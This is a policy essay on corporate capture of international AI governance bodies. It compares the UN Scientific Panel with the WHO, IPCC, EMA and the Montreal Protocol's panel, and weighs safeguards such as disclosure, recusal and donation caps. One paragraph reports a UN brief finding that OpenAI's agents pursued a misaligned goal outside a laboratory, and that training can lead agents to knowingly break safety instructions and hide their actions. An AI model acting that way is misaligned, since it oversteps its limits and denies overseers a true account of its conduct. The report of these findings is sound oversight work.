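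A company can also influence the agenda so that the organisation never asks questions whose answers might be unfavourable to the company. It might pay for the first workshops on a subject, publish the first benchmark and define the main terms, and a busy organisation may adopt all three because nothing else exists. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* described the two companies as calling for external checks while developing private oversight systems. If a private system is the first to work, it could become the default for what a check covers.

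This form of capture leaves little evidence, but outsiders could compare the organisation's work programme with independent incident reports and with the questions that researchers outside companies want answered. It would be suspicious if the programme repeatedly omitted topics that pose legal or commercial problems for companies. An omission that every expert group shares probably has a more ordinary explanation, such as a lack of good methods.

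Prestige is the least visible channel. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak describes how regulators can come to share the views of people they admire, identify with or meet socially. He calls this cultural capture, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) showed how strong the effects of prestige can be by sending the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. Among reviewers who saw only the name of its little-known author, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only the name of the other author, a Nobel laureate.

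High-level commissions give company leaders a similar advantage. According to Common Dreams, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chair the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission. Its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. A group like this can attract money and attention that poorer countries need. The organisation could check whether its reviewers defer too much to companies by removing the company's name from some of the safety claims they review. If reviewers demand much more evidence for the anonymous claims, they have been accepting the company's name in place of evidence.

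### Evidence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the most direct study of capture by AI companies. They asked what would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

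Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence universities through funding and other ties. Nine mentioned information management, seven influence through status, and seven influence over the media.

These counts depend on what experts notice, so they may understate how much the less visible channels change policy. Lobbying is easier to see than a grant that discourages a research project. The interviews were also about American policy. An international organisation has no election campaigns for companies to fund, but companies can approach it through dozens of governments, few of which have many AI specialists of their own. Agenda-setting would probably matter at least as much there as it does in American policy.

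Other researchers have since listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate and knowledge, and breaking or stretching existing laws. Companies often argued that regulation stifles innovation or harms the national interest. The list is useful for designing safeguards, but the counts reflect what journalists report, and a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily captured the regulator. Neither this work nor the interviews traced a particular rule from a company's request to a worse outcome for the public, as Carpenter and Moss would require.

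### The dispute over the UN Scientific Panel

Governments negotiating the UN Scientific Panel disagreed about how far to keep themselves out of its work but broadly agreed on protecting it from large technology companies, according to Oweke. The third draft of the founding resolution made disclosing conflicts of interest mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. But governments couldn't agree on detailed rules of procedure and left the panel's leaders to write them.

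According to Oweke, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists a head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta, and the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a Stanford professor. Nobody on the page works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

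Company ties also extend beyond the United States. One member is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and another founded Alibaba's cloud business but has since moved to a Chinese research laboratory. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated. The UN record of the meeting shows that the objection concerned links to a state-owned bank. A count of only American employees would miss ties like this, where the company is also tied to a government.

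The four company staff on the forty-member panel can't outvote the rest, but votes may matter less than who drafts each chapter. If the panel formed working groups of eight at random, about 61% of them would include at least one of the four. But members are likely to join the groups that fit their expertise, so company staff could have more influence on the chapters about frontier models. Because the panel works by broad consensus, any persistent member also has some power to soften a sentence.

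The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The panel's secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its job without their contributions.

A week after the report appeared, Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, criticised it for giving no amounts or conditions for these gifts and no declarations of members' interests. They also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, since this emphasis matched the research of some prominent members. They wrote that they did not doubt those members' integrity and that the missing information was "not evidence of capture", but they complained that readers had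 no way to check for it.

The critics disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network, but it published the critique of the panel despite the shared donor, so a funding link doesn't by itself show how a recipient will behave.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's reliance on evidence from developers. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, gives an example. It claims that the report's box on dangerous hacking abilities relies on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's own security programme. If so, the sources are not independent of each other. But the panel had few alternatives, because Anthropic had restricted the model in question to selected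 partners. The panel seems to have depended on companies' information, which could mislead readers even if no company tried to influence the panel.

Another criticism, made by Salvaggio (2026) in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, is that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the human designers mentioned in earlier definitions, which makes AI seem to come from nowhere. That would suit companies that want to avoid blame. However, Salvaggio attributes the change to an attempt at neutrality, and quotes a passage from the report that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

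The sharpest accusation came in September from Byline Times, a British news outlet. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) claimed that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the panel assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". That word could mean quite different things. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), for instance, states that identifying a potential conflict does not automatically mean that one exists.

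Some links of this general kind are public. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has support from Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The investment is more relevant than the grant because an investor can gain when a company does well. But LawZero's funders also pay for research on the dangers of these companies' products. To show capture, a critic would have to find a conclusion that the panel softened or left out for a funder's benefit.

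The panel does not appear to have published a detailed answer to either critique. Before either appeared, the United Nations had set out the panel's general position that members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. According to the preliminary report, each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary.

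If Kahl is right, the declarations exist and the dispute is largely over whether the public should see them. The IPCC also keeps individual declarations private, but a standing committee reviews them. With the UN panel, outsiders have to trust that the review was good enough.

Kahl's main concern is that one person can hold several roles, each under separate rules, while nobody checks how they interact. A British minister told the House of Lords that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, for which Bengio is an outside adviser. The minister said the advisers have no part in choosing individual grants, but did not answer a question about what interests they had declared. Kahl presents this as a question for institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. The Alignment Project also has money from AI companies, and a declaration form that asks only about employers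 and shareholdings could miss such an indirect connection.

The panel's work so far gives some evidence against capture. Its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in found that OpenAI's agents had pursued a misaligned goal outside a laboratory. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Every frontier developer uses such methods, so the finding is uncomfortable for the whole industry. However, the brief is only a moderate test of the panel's independence, because OpenAI had already admitted the incident and employs no member of the panel, although Microsoft, a major shareholder, employs one. A critical finding about Google, Meta or Salesforce, based on evidence that the company disputed, would be a better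 test.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the critics have shown that companies and donors had opportunities to influence the panel, but not that they used those opportunities to change any of its conclusions.

### Tobacco, shipping and food

Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry working against an international organisation. In 1999, the WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, appointed four experts to examine what tobacco companies had done to the organisation. They had unusually good evidence because lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Their report, published in 2000, found that the companies had tried to reduce the WHO's budget for tobacco control, set other UN agencies against the WHO, and persuade developing countries that tobacco control was a concern for rich countries.

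Much of this work went through people and groups that seemed independent. A growers' association that the companies directed and funded lobbied the FAO about farmers' livelihoods. An adviser with ties to the industry sat on a committee of the WHO's office for the Americas. The companies also prepared to discredit the WHO cancer agency's study of second-hand smoke. Ong and Glantz (2000) report that Philip Morris budgeted $2 million for this in one year, while the study cost at most $3 million over a decade. The study estimated a 16% higher risk of lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, but it was too small for the result to be statistically significant. Before the study was published in 1998, a British newspaper told readers that passive smoking did not cause cancer.

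The documents prove that the companies intended to subvert the WHO and acted on that intent, which is the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The effect is less certain. The four experts believed the companies had slowed tobacco control around the world, but they could not measure by how much, and many governments had their own reasons to protect tobacco growers and tax revenue. The WHO's members still adopted a treaty on tobacco control in 2003, which makes it hard to argue that the companies controlled the organisation.

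An AI organisation could learn from the tobacco companies' methods without assuming that AI developers are like tobacco firms. The WHO's success would have shrunk the tobacco companies' main market, whereas AI companies can gain from reliable safety standards if customers trust them more as a result. Outsiders needed a court to find out what had happened at the WHO, so an AI organisation that waited for comparable evidence might wait for decades.

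At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, company staff can sit in national delegations. InfluenceMap (2017), a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found that business interests partly represented 31% of the countries at a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee. Some countries let private companies run their ship registries and represent them at the IMO. In 2015, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, went to the IMO to ask for limits on emissions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the American company that runs the islands' registry had been representing the country there. The islands could disappear under rising seas, so the country's interests differed from the company's.

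That case comes closer to proof than the 31% does, because it identifies a country and a policy on which the two disagreed. The total alone shows only that companies had access. Company delegates may have supplied facts, pushed for weaker rules, or just listened, and a government can send company staff because it already agrees with them. Industry also does not always want delay. In October 2025, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone a decision on charging ships for emissions, after the United States threatened countries that supported the charge. The main international association of shipowners had backed the charge, although several large Greek owners opposed it.

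The best-known count of who attends meetings of Codex, the food standards body, is in *Cracking the Codex* (Avery, Drake and Lang, 1993). It covers about 2,600 participants between 1989 and 1991. Roughly a quarter represented industry, and about 1% represented public interest groups. The WTO later gave Codex standards legal weight, so companies have probably had more reason to attend since then.

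The imbalance was large enough to affect whose problems the committees heard about, but it does not show that the resulting standards were unsafe. Later votes on hormones and ractopamine were so close that a few delegations could have decided them. However, separate panels of scientists had judged the permitted residues safe. A better study would compare how similar countries voted with and without company staff in their delegations. Even then, it would be hard to separate the staff's influence from the country's own interests, because countries with large meat exporters are more likely both to send company staff and to want permissive rules.

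### Two opposite worries

Many critics fear that AI companies will weaken safety rules, and documents support this fear in at least one important case. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had given European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as inherently high-risk. The year after officials received the paper, the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act without earlier wording that treated such systems as inherently high-risk. This sequence is consistent with capture, but other companies lobbied for the same change, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models. Whether the public lost out depends on how the final duties compare with those the legislators gave up.

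Other critics fear that companies will promote safety rules that suit them. Testing has fixed costs, which are easier for a large company to bear. If a mandatory assessment costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a company with $20 million would spend 25%. Established developers could also direct attention to hypothetical disasters and away from present harms for which people might sue them. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that evaluations and alignment techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that companies control.

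This second worry has good replies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but for the most capable models, and by 2025 he told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power or capability also spares most small companies. Many scientists with no stake in an AI company worry about catastrophic risks, so a body that studies those risks may simply be responding to the evidence.

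Both worries can be true of the same company, which might warn about future dangers in public and oppose binding rules in private. Companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports more regulation. An organisation that listened to only one of these companies could serve that company's interests against the other's. It would help to ask whether a company supports rules that would constrain its own next model, since it gives up little by supporting restrictions on everyone else.

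The first worry has stronger evidence, and Wei's experts were mostly concerned about weak or missing rules. But the second may be more relevant to a new organisation. A body without licensing powers can't keep competitors out of the market, though it will have to choose what to study and whose definitions to use. The *Framework* adds that other interests also need watching. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media businesses could all lose income to AI, and might press for safety rules that mainly protect their jobs.

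### The cost of excluding company experts

The simplest response would be to exclude everyone with company ties. An EU (2025) regulation does this for the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group, had urged the European Commission to apply the requirement strictly. It quotes David Michaels, a former American safety official, who holds that a conflict of interest can't be managed and has to be eliminated. The group thought Europe had plenty of good academics to choose from.

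The opposing argument is that such a panel may not understand what it is assessing. Ressa said at the UN briefing that companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. An academic who has never trained a very large model may not know which shortcuts developers take under pressure, or which reassuring explanations are implausible. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies use insights from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest.

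The IPCC's experience suggests that an assessment can include company experts without being compromised. Scientists from ExxonMobil have served as IPCC authors, and the reports still identify fossil fuels as the main cause of global warming. But those scientists worked among hundreds of authors, on a subject where universities and public agencies hold most of the data. In an AI assessment, fewer authors would be able to contradict the company experts.

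The argument that the organisation needs company experts because outsiders lack their knowledge is strongest for people who build or test frontier models. It is weaker for those who apply AI to health or agriculture, because plenty of academics do that too. Even the best-placed employees usually can't share their employer's secrets, such as training records and incident logs, with an international panel, so they mainly contribute judgment and experience.

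## Which safeguards against capture have worked elsewhere?

An organisation that needs company experts can still limit what those experts and their employers' money can influence. Other international bodies have tried this, with mixed results. The WHO wrote detailed rules but struggled to apply them. A panel under the Montreal Protocol admitted industry experts and still helped governments phase out the industry's products.

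### The WHO's rules for outside bodies

The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) sorts the outside bodies the WHO deals with into four categories: non-governmental organisations, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. The strictest rules apply to companies. A charity or institute that isn't independent of its commercial sponsors also counts as a company. This rule would have covered the growers' association that tobacco companies secretly directed, but only if the WHO had known the companies were directing it.

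Before working with an outside body, WHO staff check who runs and funds it, and then separately assess the risks of the proposed project. The body has to disclose its income, funders, governing members and main affiliations, and update this information every year. A summary goes into a public online register. The WHO refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries, and doesn't accept staff on loan from any company.

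The WHO's conditions on company money are the most useful part of its rules for an AI organisation. The WHO can't spend this money on setting policies, norms or standards, or let a programme become dependent on it. Donors get no say in how a programme runs. A company with a direct commercial interest in a project's outcome generally can't fund it, except in some clinical trials and product development. If the interest is only indirect, the WHO is supposed to invite other companies in the same position to contribute.

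Compliance has fallen well short of the written rules. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) examined how the WHO consulted outside groups on alcohol policy between 2019 and 2021. The WHO's background checks appeared inadequate, and it published no minutes of its online meeting with the alcohol industry. Organisations with known links to tobacco took part in both online consultations studied, despite the ban. Submissions from groups linked to the alcohol industry rose from 43 in the first consultation to 63 in the second. The WHO didn't publish respondents' declarations of interests for the second consultation, so the researchers worked out the links from the groups' websites. They used only public documents, so the WHO may have made checks they couldn't see.

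Even the tobacco ban is hard to apply. WHO's *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018) extends it to groups that have tobacco companies as funders or members. A large business association may not know whether every member has tobacco ties, and WHO (2019) listed the required declaration among its problems in implementing the framework. Governments have also fallen short on the tobacco treaty, which commits them to protect health policy from the industry. Fooks et al. (2017) checked 155 parties and found that they had implemented 16% of the recommendations for doing so.

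Negotiating the framework was also the "most protracted and fractious" part of the WHO's reforms, according to *Towards Preventing and Managing Conflict of Interest in Nutrition Policy*. A 2019 evaluation called the framework coherent, but found that staff applied it in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner" and had too few resources for the job. *Engagement with NSAs*, a set of notes by the campaign network People's Health Movement, quotes the evaluation as reporting that staff saw the WHO as "increasingly paralysed" by many kinds of rules. An AI organisation with a few dozen employees would need a much shorter set of rules, and at least one person whose main job was to apply them.

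Other critics think the rules themselves are too lenient. The framework lets the WHO work with a company when the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Rodwin (2020), in *WHO's Attempt to Navigate Commercial Influence and Conflicts of Interest*, objects to a similar approach in the WHO's guidance on nutrition, because it includes no separate check for conflicts of interest. A separate check matters because an official who badly wants a project to go ahead will probably overestimate its benefits.

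The framework also lets the WHO's director-general relax procedures in a health emergency, provided the director-general tells member states without undue delay. Third World Network, a campaign group, complained in 2023 that member states had never received such a notice. An AI organisation would need a similar exception, since it can't spend weeks on background checks while rogue agents are attacking a company's servers. The exception could lapse after 30 days unless member states renewed it, so an official who wanted to keep using it would have to tell them.

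### Rules for individual experts

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the IPCC after it was found to have made an error about how soon Himalayan glaciers might disappear. The council recommended a rigorous policy, which governments adopted the next year. Under this policy, a conflict is a current interest that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions don't count as conflicts, and the IPCC tries to balance them by choosing authors with different views.

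The IPCC normally excludes experts whose conflicts of interest can't be resolved. It can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, if it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly. A similar exception would suit AI, where only a handful of people may understand a particular training method. But an organisation short of experts might soon judge too many contributions to be unique.

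Companies aren't the only source of conflicts of interest. In May 2011, the IPCC announced a report on renewable energy with a press release that led with a scenario in which renewables supplied close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. A Greenpeace employee had helped to write the scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it, which put him in a poor position to judge whether the scenario deserved the attention. In AI, people who design a benchmark often sit on the panels that decide how much weight benchmarks deserve, so a recusal rule should cover an expert's own work as well as their employer's.

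The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which advises the EU on whether to approve medicines, relies much more on public disclosure than the IPCC does. Its experts declare their interests every year, and anyone can search the declarations online, as Tucker and colleagues note. The IPCC keeps such declarations private.

The EMA's exclusions depend on the kind of interest, how recent it is and what role the expert would play. A current employee of a drug company can't take part in assessments, but can answer questions as an expert witness before leaving the room. Someone who has recently consulted for a company usually faces restrictions for three years. A person who led the development of a medicine can never help to assess it.

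These rules became stricter under outside pressure. In 2012 the EU's auditors examined four agencies, including the EMA, and found that none managed conflicts of interest adequately. The EMA can apply strict rules because national regulators supply it with thousands of experts, most of whom have never worked on the medicine in question, but frontier AI has no comparable pool of experts.

The EMA gets roughly nine tenths of its income from drug company fees, but EU law sets those fees, so a company can't pay less after an unfavourable opinion. Critics still worry that an agency funded this way will come to see companies as its customers. For an AI organisation, a compulsory fee on developers would be safer than an equally large donation, though only states could impose the fee.

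### Why the Montreal Protocol's panel could include industry

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, mainly targeted CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), set up in 1990, tells governments which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Much of the panel's expertise has come from people who worked for or advised the industries that used these chemicals.

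Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, individual governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and a meeting of all parties to the Montreal Protocol appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries. Five technical committees, each with about 20 members, cover particular uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. The panel publishes a list of the expertise it needs, which makes it harder for a government to nominate someone who is well connected but lacks relevant expertise.

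Members of the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) disclose their interests every year and report any significant change within 30 days. They must declare patents, shares, jobs, consultancies and research grants, as well as some of their partners' interests and whoever pays for their work on the panel. The declarations are public. In the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members*, for example, a British refrigeration consultant declares that his clients include trade associations and companies. He can serve because other members can see these ties and take them into account.

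A member with a conflict of interest may have to leave a discussion, or may join the discussion but not the decision. If the member disagrees, three quarters of the other panel members can impose the recusal. A member can refuse to disclose confidential commercial information, but must say so and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

The panel's limited task also protects it. TEAP can report that a solvent works and what it costs, but it doesn't recommend policy. Its reports must include minority views, and it forwards the technical committees' reports to governments with no changes except agreed corrections. Its meetings are closed to observers, so members can speak more freely, but the public has to rely on the declarations and the final text.

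Before TEAP existed, governments had nobody to settle disputes about costs. In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the chemical industry each published a study of controls on CFCs, with opposite conclusions (TEAP, 2007). Once the panel was working, governments tightened the treaty quickly. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Worsening news about the ozone layer was a major reason, but governments would have found it harder to agree without credible advice that industry could cope.

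Companies had their own reasons to want accurate advice. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that international rules offered DuPont, the largest CFC producer, new and more profitable markets when CFCs were earning less. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how leading chemical companies first opposed a binding agreement, then supported it and helped it succeed.

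The companies that used CFCs were at least as important as those that made them. Electronics companies found that they could make circuit boards without cleaning them with a CFC solvent, which saved money, according to the IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy group, estimates that recycling, lower emissions and switching to different methods replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances. Most of these solutions were not patented. If a producer told governments that everyone needed its new chemicals, an engineer from a company that had managed without them could correct it.

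The record is less impressive for methyl bromide, a pesticide used to treat soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions where growers had no feasible alternative, and American strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. TEAP's specialists advised on requests for exemptions. Farmers differ in soil, climate and costs, so the specialists had a harder time showing that one farmer's alternative would work for another. The users also wanted to keep the chemical, so fewer people in the industry had a reason to argue against it.

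Some of the conditions that helped TEAP also exist in the AI industry. Developers with good safeguards could gain from rules that their rivals would struggle to meet. Businesses that use AI want models that don't leak data or delete files, and could report failures that developers would prefer to play down. An AI panel should therefore recruit some of its industry experts from banks, hospitals and software companies that buy models.

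But users of CFCs could test a substitute in their own factories, whereas a bank that uses an AI model can't examine how the developer trained it or what it does inside the developer's offices. Few companies build frontier models, so a panel can't easily balance one company's expert with several others who know as much. TEAP's members advised on how to meet a target that governments had already made binding, while an AI panel would often have to advise on whether a danger exists at all, and its answer could lead to the first binding rules.

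TEAP's rule on confidential information would be a particular problem because it would exclude developers' employees from the topics they know best. The organisation could instead let them answer questions as witnesses, as the EMA does, and have others do the drafting. It would still get most of their knowledge, though it would lose some of their judgment.

### Rules and proposals for AI panels

The scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act is the closest existing test of strict exclusion. In 2025 the European Commission invited applications for its 60 places. The Act bars the experts from having ties to AI providers, requires them to publish a declaration of interests, and requires the AI Office to "actively manage" potential conflicts. In its letter to the Commission, ICCL argued that active management would be impossible because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and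 academics.

ICCL also argued that an AI developer could get a penalty overturned by challenging the impartiality of the experts behind it. In March 2024, the EU's highest court sided with D&A Pharma, a drug company that had challenged a decision based on the EMA's advice, partly because of doubts about the impartiality of the agency's experts. Weak conflict-of-interest rules can therefore give a company both influence over a decision and grounds to challenge one it dislikes.

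ICCL's letter claimed that companies had captured much of academia, but also that the Commission would easily find enough excellent academics without conflicts. If the first claim is right, the second needs more support than the letter gives. As a fallback, ICCL proposed putting experts with conflicts on the Act's advisory forum, where companies and civil society groups have seats anyway. The Commission adopted the bar on ties to providers because the law required it, but the panel is too new for anyone to know how much expertise the bar has excluded.

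The Oxford paper *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) similarly recommended a central committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current job in industry or government and no significant consulting income from either. Former employees could serve. Companies would have a separate advisory council that met the committee at least three times a year, commented on drafts and could add a footnote to the annual report if its members agreed unanimously. Civil society would have a council with the same rights.

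The proposal set looser rules for the working groups that would do the detailed research. Each would have 15 to 20 members, of whom up to three could have ties to industry or civil society. Company experts could explain technical points without controlling the report. Morse and colleagues also wanted a council of 40 states that could change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. This would have given governments more influence over the report, even as the limits on membership reduced the influence of industry and civil society.

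The UN adopted some of this. It held an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed a list of experts, and the panel's first report came out in time for the Global Dialogue. But states created a single panel of forty members with no bar on company employees, and the industry council does not appear to exist. They also left out the council of states, and its absence probably helped the panel's independence.

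Tucker and colleagues made five recommendations in July 2026, after the panel's preliminary report:

- The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, setting priorities and deciding what counts as consensus.
- It should publish summaries of its meetings, the evidence it receives and its replies to expert comments.
- It should set out disagreements openly and state how confident it is in each finding.
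- Members' interests and the size and conditions of every donation should be public, and a standing committee should enforce rules on recusal.
- Money should come from a common pool, with a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that runs the secretariat.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the UN had fully adopted any of the five. The panel can carry out the first three itself at fairly low cost. IPCC authors already use a shared scale of confidence in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The last two depend on member states and the UN Secretariat, which would have to provide staff and money.

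The second recommendation has the most doubtful benefits. TEAP does roughly the opposite. It keeps its meetings and drafts closed, so its members can admit uncertainty or change their minds without embarrassing an employer. Publishing the evidence and the replies to comments would let outsiders check the report without exposing every exchange. The declarations seem more urgent, because the UN already collects them and industry experts serve on TEAP even though theirs are public.

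### Which safeguard blocks which channel?

Each safeguard in the table works mainly against one or two channels of influence, so an organisation that adopted only the easiest safeguards would leave the other channels open.

| Safeguard | Channel it mainly blocks | Cost in expertise or speed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden money and ties | Paperwork; some experts may decline to serve | Conflicts that everyone can see but nobody acts on |
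| Recusal | Experts judging their own work or employer | Loss of the best-informed person on a topic | Informal advice; the choice of topics |
| Pooled funds | Donors setting the agenda | Slower decisions; donors may give less | Fear of losing the largest donor |
| Donation caps | Dependence on one company | A smaller research budget | Several donors with the same interests |
| Cooling-off periods | Movement of staff between companies and the organisation | Fewer recruits, with older knowledge | Friendships and shared assumptions |
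| Balanced membership | Prestige; a narrow agenda | Slower agreement | Company experts may still know the most |
| Guaranteed publication | Suppressed or softened findings | Companies may share less | Evidence the company never hands over |

Disclosure takes the least effort of these safeguards and is the easiest to overrate. It helps only if somebody reads the forms and can act on them, which didn't happen in the WHO's work on alcohol. Recusal makes disclosure somewhat more effective, but a person or committee that doesn't depend on the expert concerned has to decide on it. TEAP's members vote on each other's recusals, which works less well if they are also friends or might need the same favour later.

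Cooling-off periods need adjusting for AI. After the EMA's three-year period, a researcher's knowledge of frontier training would be badly out of date. TEAP has no cooling-off period, because its rules cover only current interests. As a compromise, the organisation could keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a year, and permanently away from any model they helped to build. People who leave the organisation could face a similar wait before joining a developer they had assessed, though the organisation might have to pay them while they wait.

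Time alone doesn't remove a financial interest. Former employees of AI companies may own shares worth more than anything the organisation could pay them, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. They could work on other companies' models only if those companies weren't close competitors, since a bad result for a rival could raise the value of their shares. For senior posts, it would be simpler to require people to sell their shares before they start.

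Guaranteed publication is the only safeguard in the table that directly addresses companies' control of information, but it comes too late to help if a company has withheld the important files. The organisation could also publish a list of what it asked for and didn't receive, so that readers could at least tell a clean result from an incomplete one.

### A donation and model access in the same month

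Suppose states give the organisation $40 million a year for research. A developer offers another $10 million a year and, in the same month, access to its next model before release. Both offers would be useful, and the company may have no bad intentions. But staff testing the model would know that its developer paid for a fifth of their research.

The organisation should handle the two offers separately, starting with access. States or other donors could replace the $10 million, but nobody else can provide this model. Access is also more urgent, because the release won't be delayed. The agreement should guarantee publication, allow only short delays for security flaws, and state that access continues whether or not the organisation takes the money. Free use of the model for these tests is part of access, but free computing for other research is a donation and should count towards any cap.

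The WHO's conditions would rule out spending the company's money on standards or tests of its own models, because the company has a direct commercial interest in both. Its interest in theoretical alignment research is less direct. The organisation could accept the company's money for this research through a common pool, if it invited other developers to contribute and the company had no part in choosing projects.

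Suppose a cap limits each company to 5% of the research budget and all companies together to 15%. With $40 million from states, the organisation could accept about $2.1 million from this developer instead of $10 million. If three companies each gave the maximum, it would receive about $7.1 million, and losing one of them would cut its budget by only 5%. The second limit is needed because the three might still share an interest in avoiding certain research.

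A cap on the whole budget can still leave one programme dependent on a single company. If the $2.1 million all went to a $3 million interpretability programme, the company would pay for 70% of it, and the programme's staff would have good reason to worry about renewal. The WHO's rule against dependence applies to individual programmes for this reason. The organisation could also ask for several years' money in advance, so that the company couldn't withdraw it after a critical report.

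Staff who negotiated the donation shouldn't test the model, and neither should anyone who recently worked for the developer or owns its shares. In a team of ten qualified testers, this rule might exclude three or four. The organisation could borrow replacements from a national institute, but they would need time to learn the system, and the developer would have to approve their access. If that took two of the four weeks before release, the organisation would have to choose between a more independent test and a more thorough one. It could let the excluded staff answer technical questions in writing and publish the exchange with the results.

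The organisation could postpone its decision about the money until after the first report on the model. If the company still wanted to give after a critical report, that would be modest evidence that it had not expected anything in return. If it withdrew the offer, the organisation would lose money it had not started to spend. The company might give the money to a university in the meantime, which would be a loss to the organisation but not necessarily to alignment research.

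None of this would stop the company from refusing access to its next model, unless member states made access a condition of selling to their governments.
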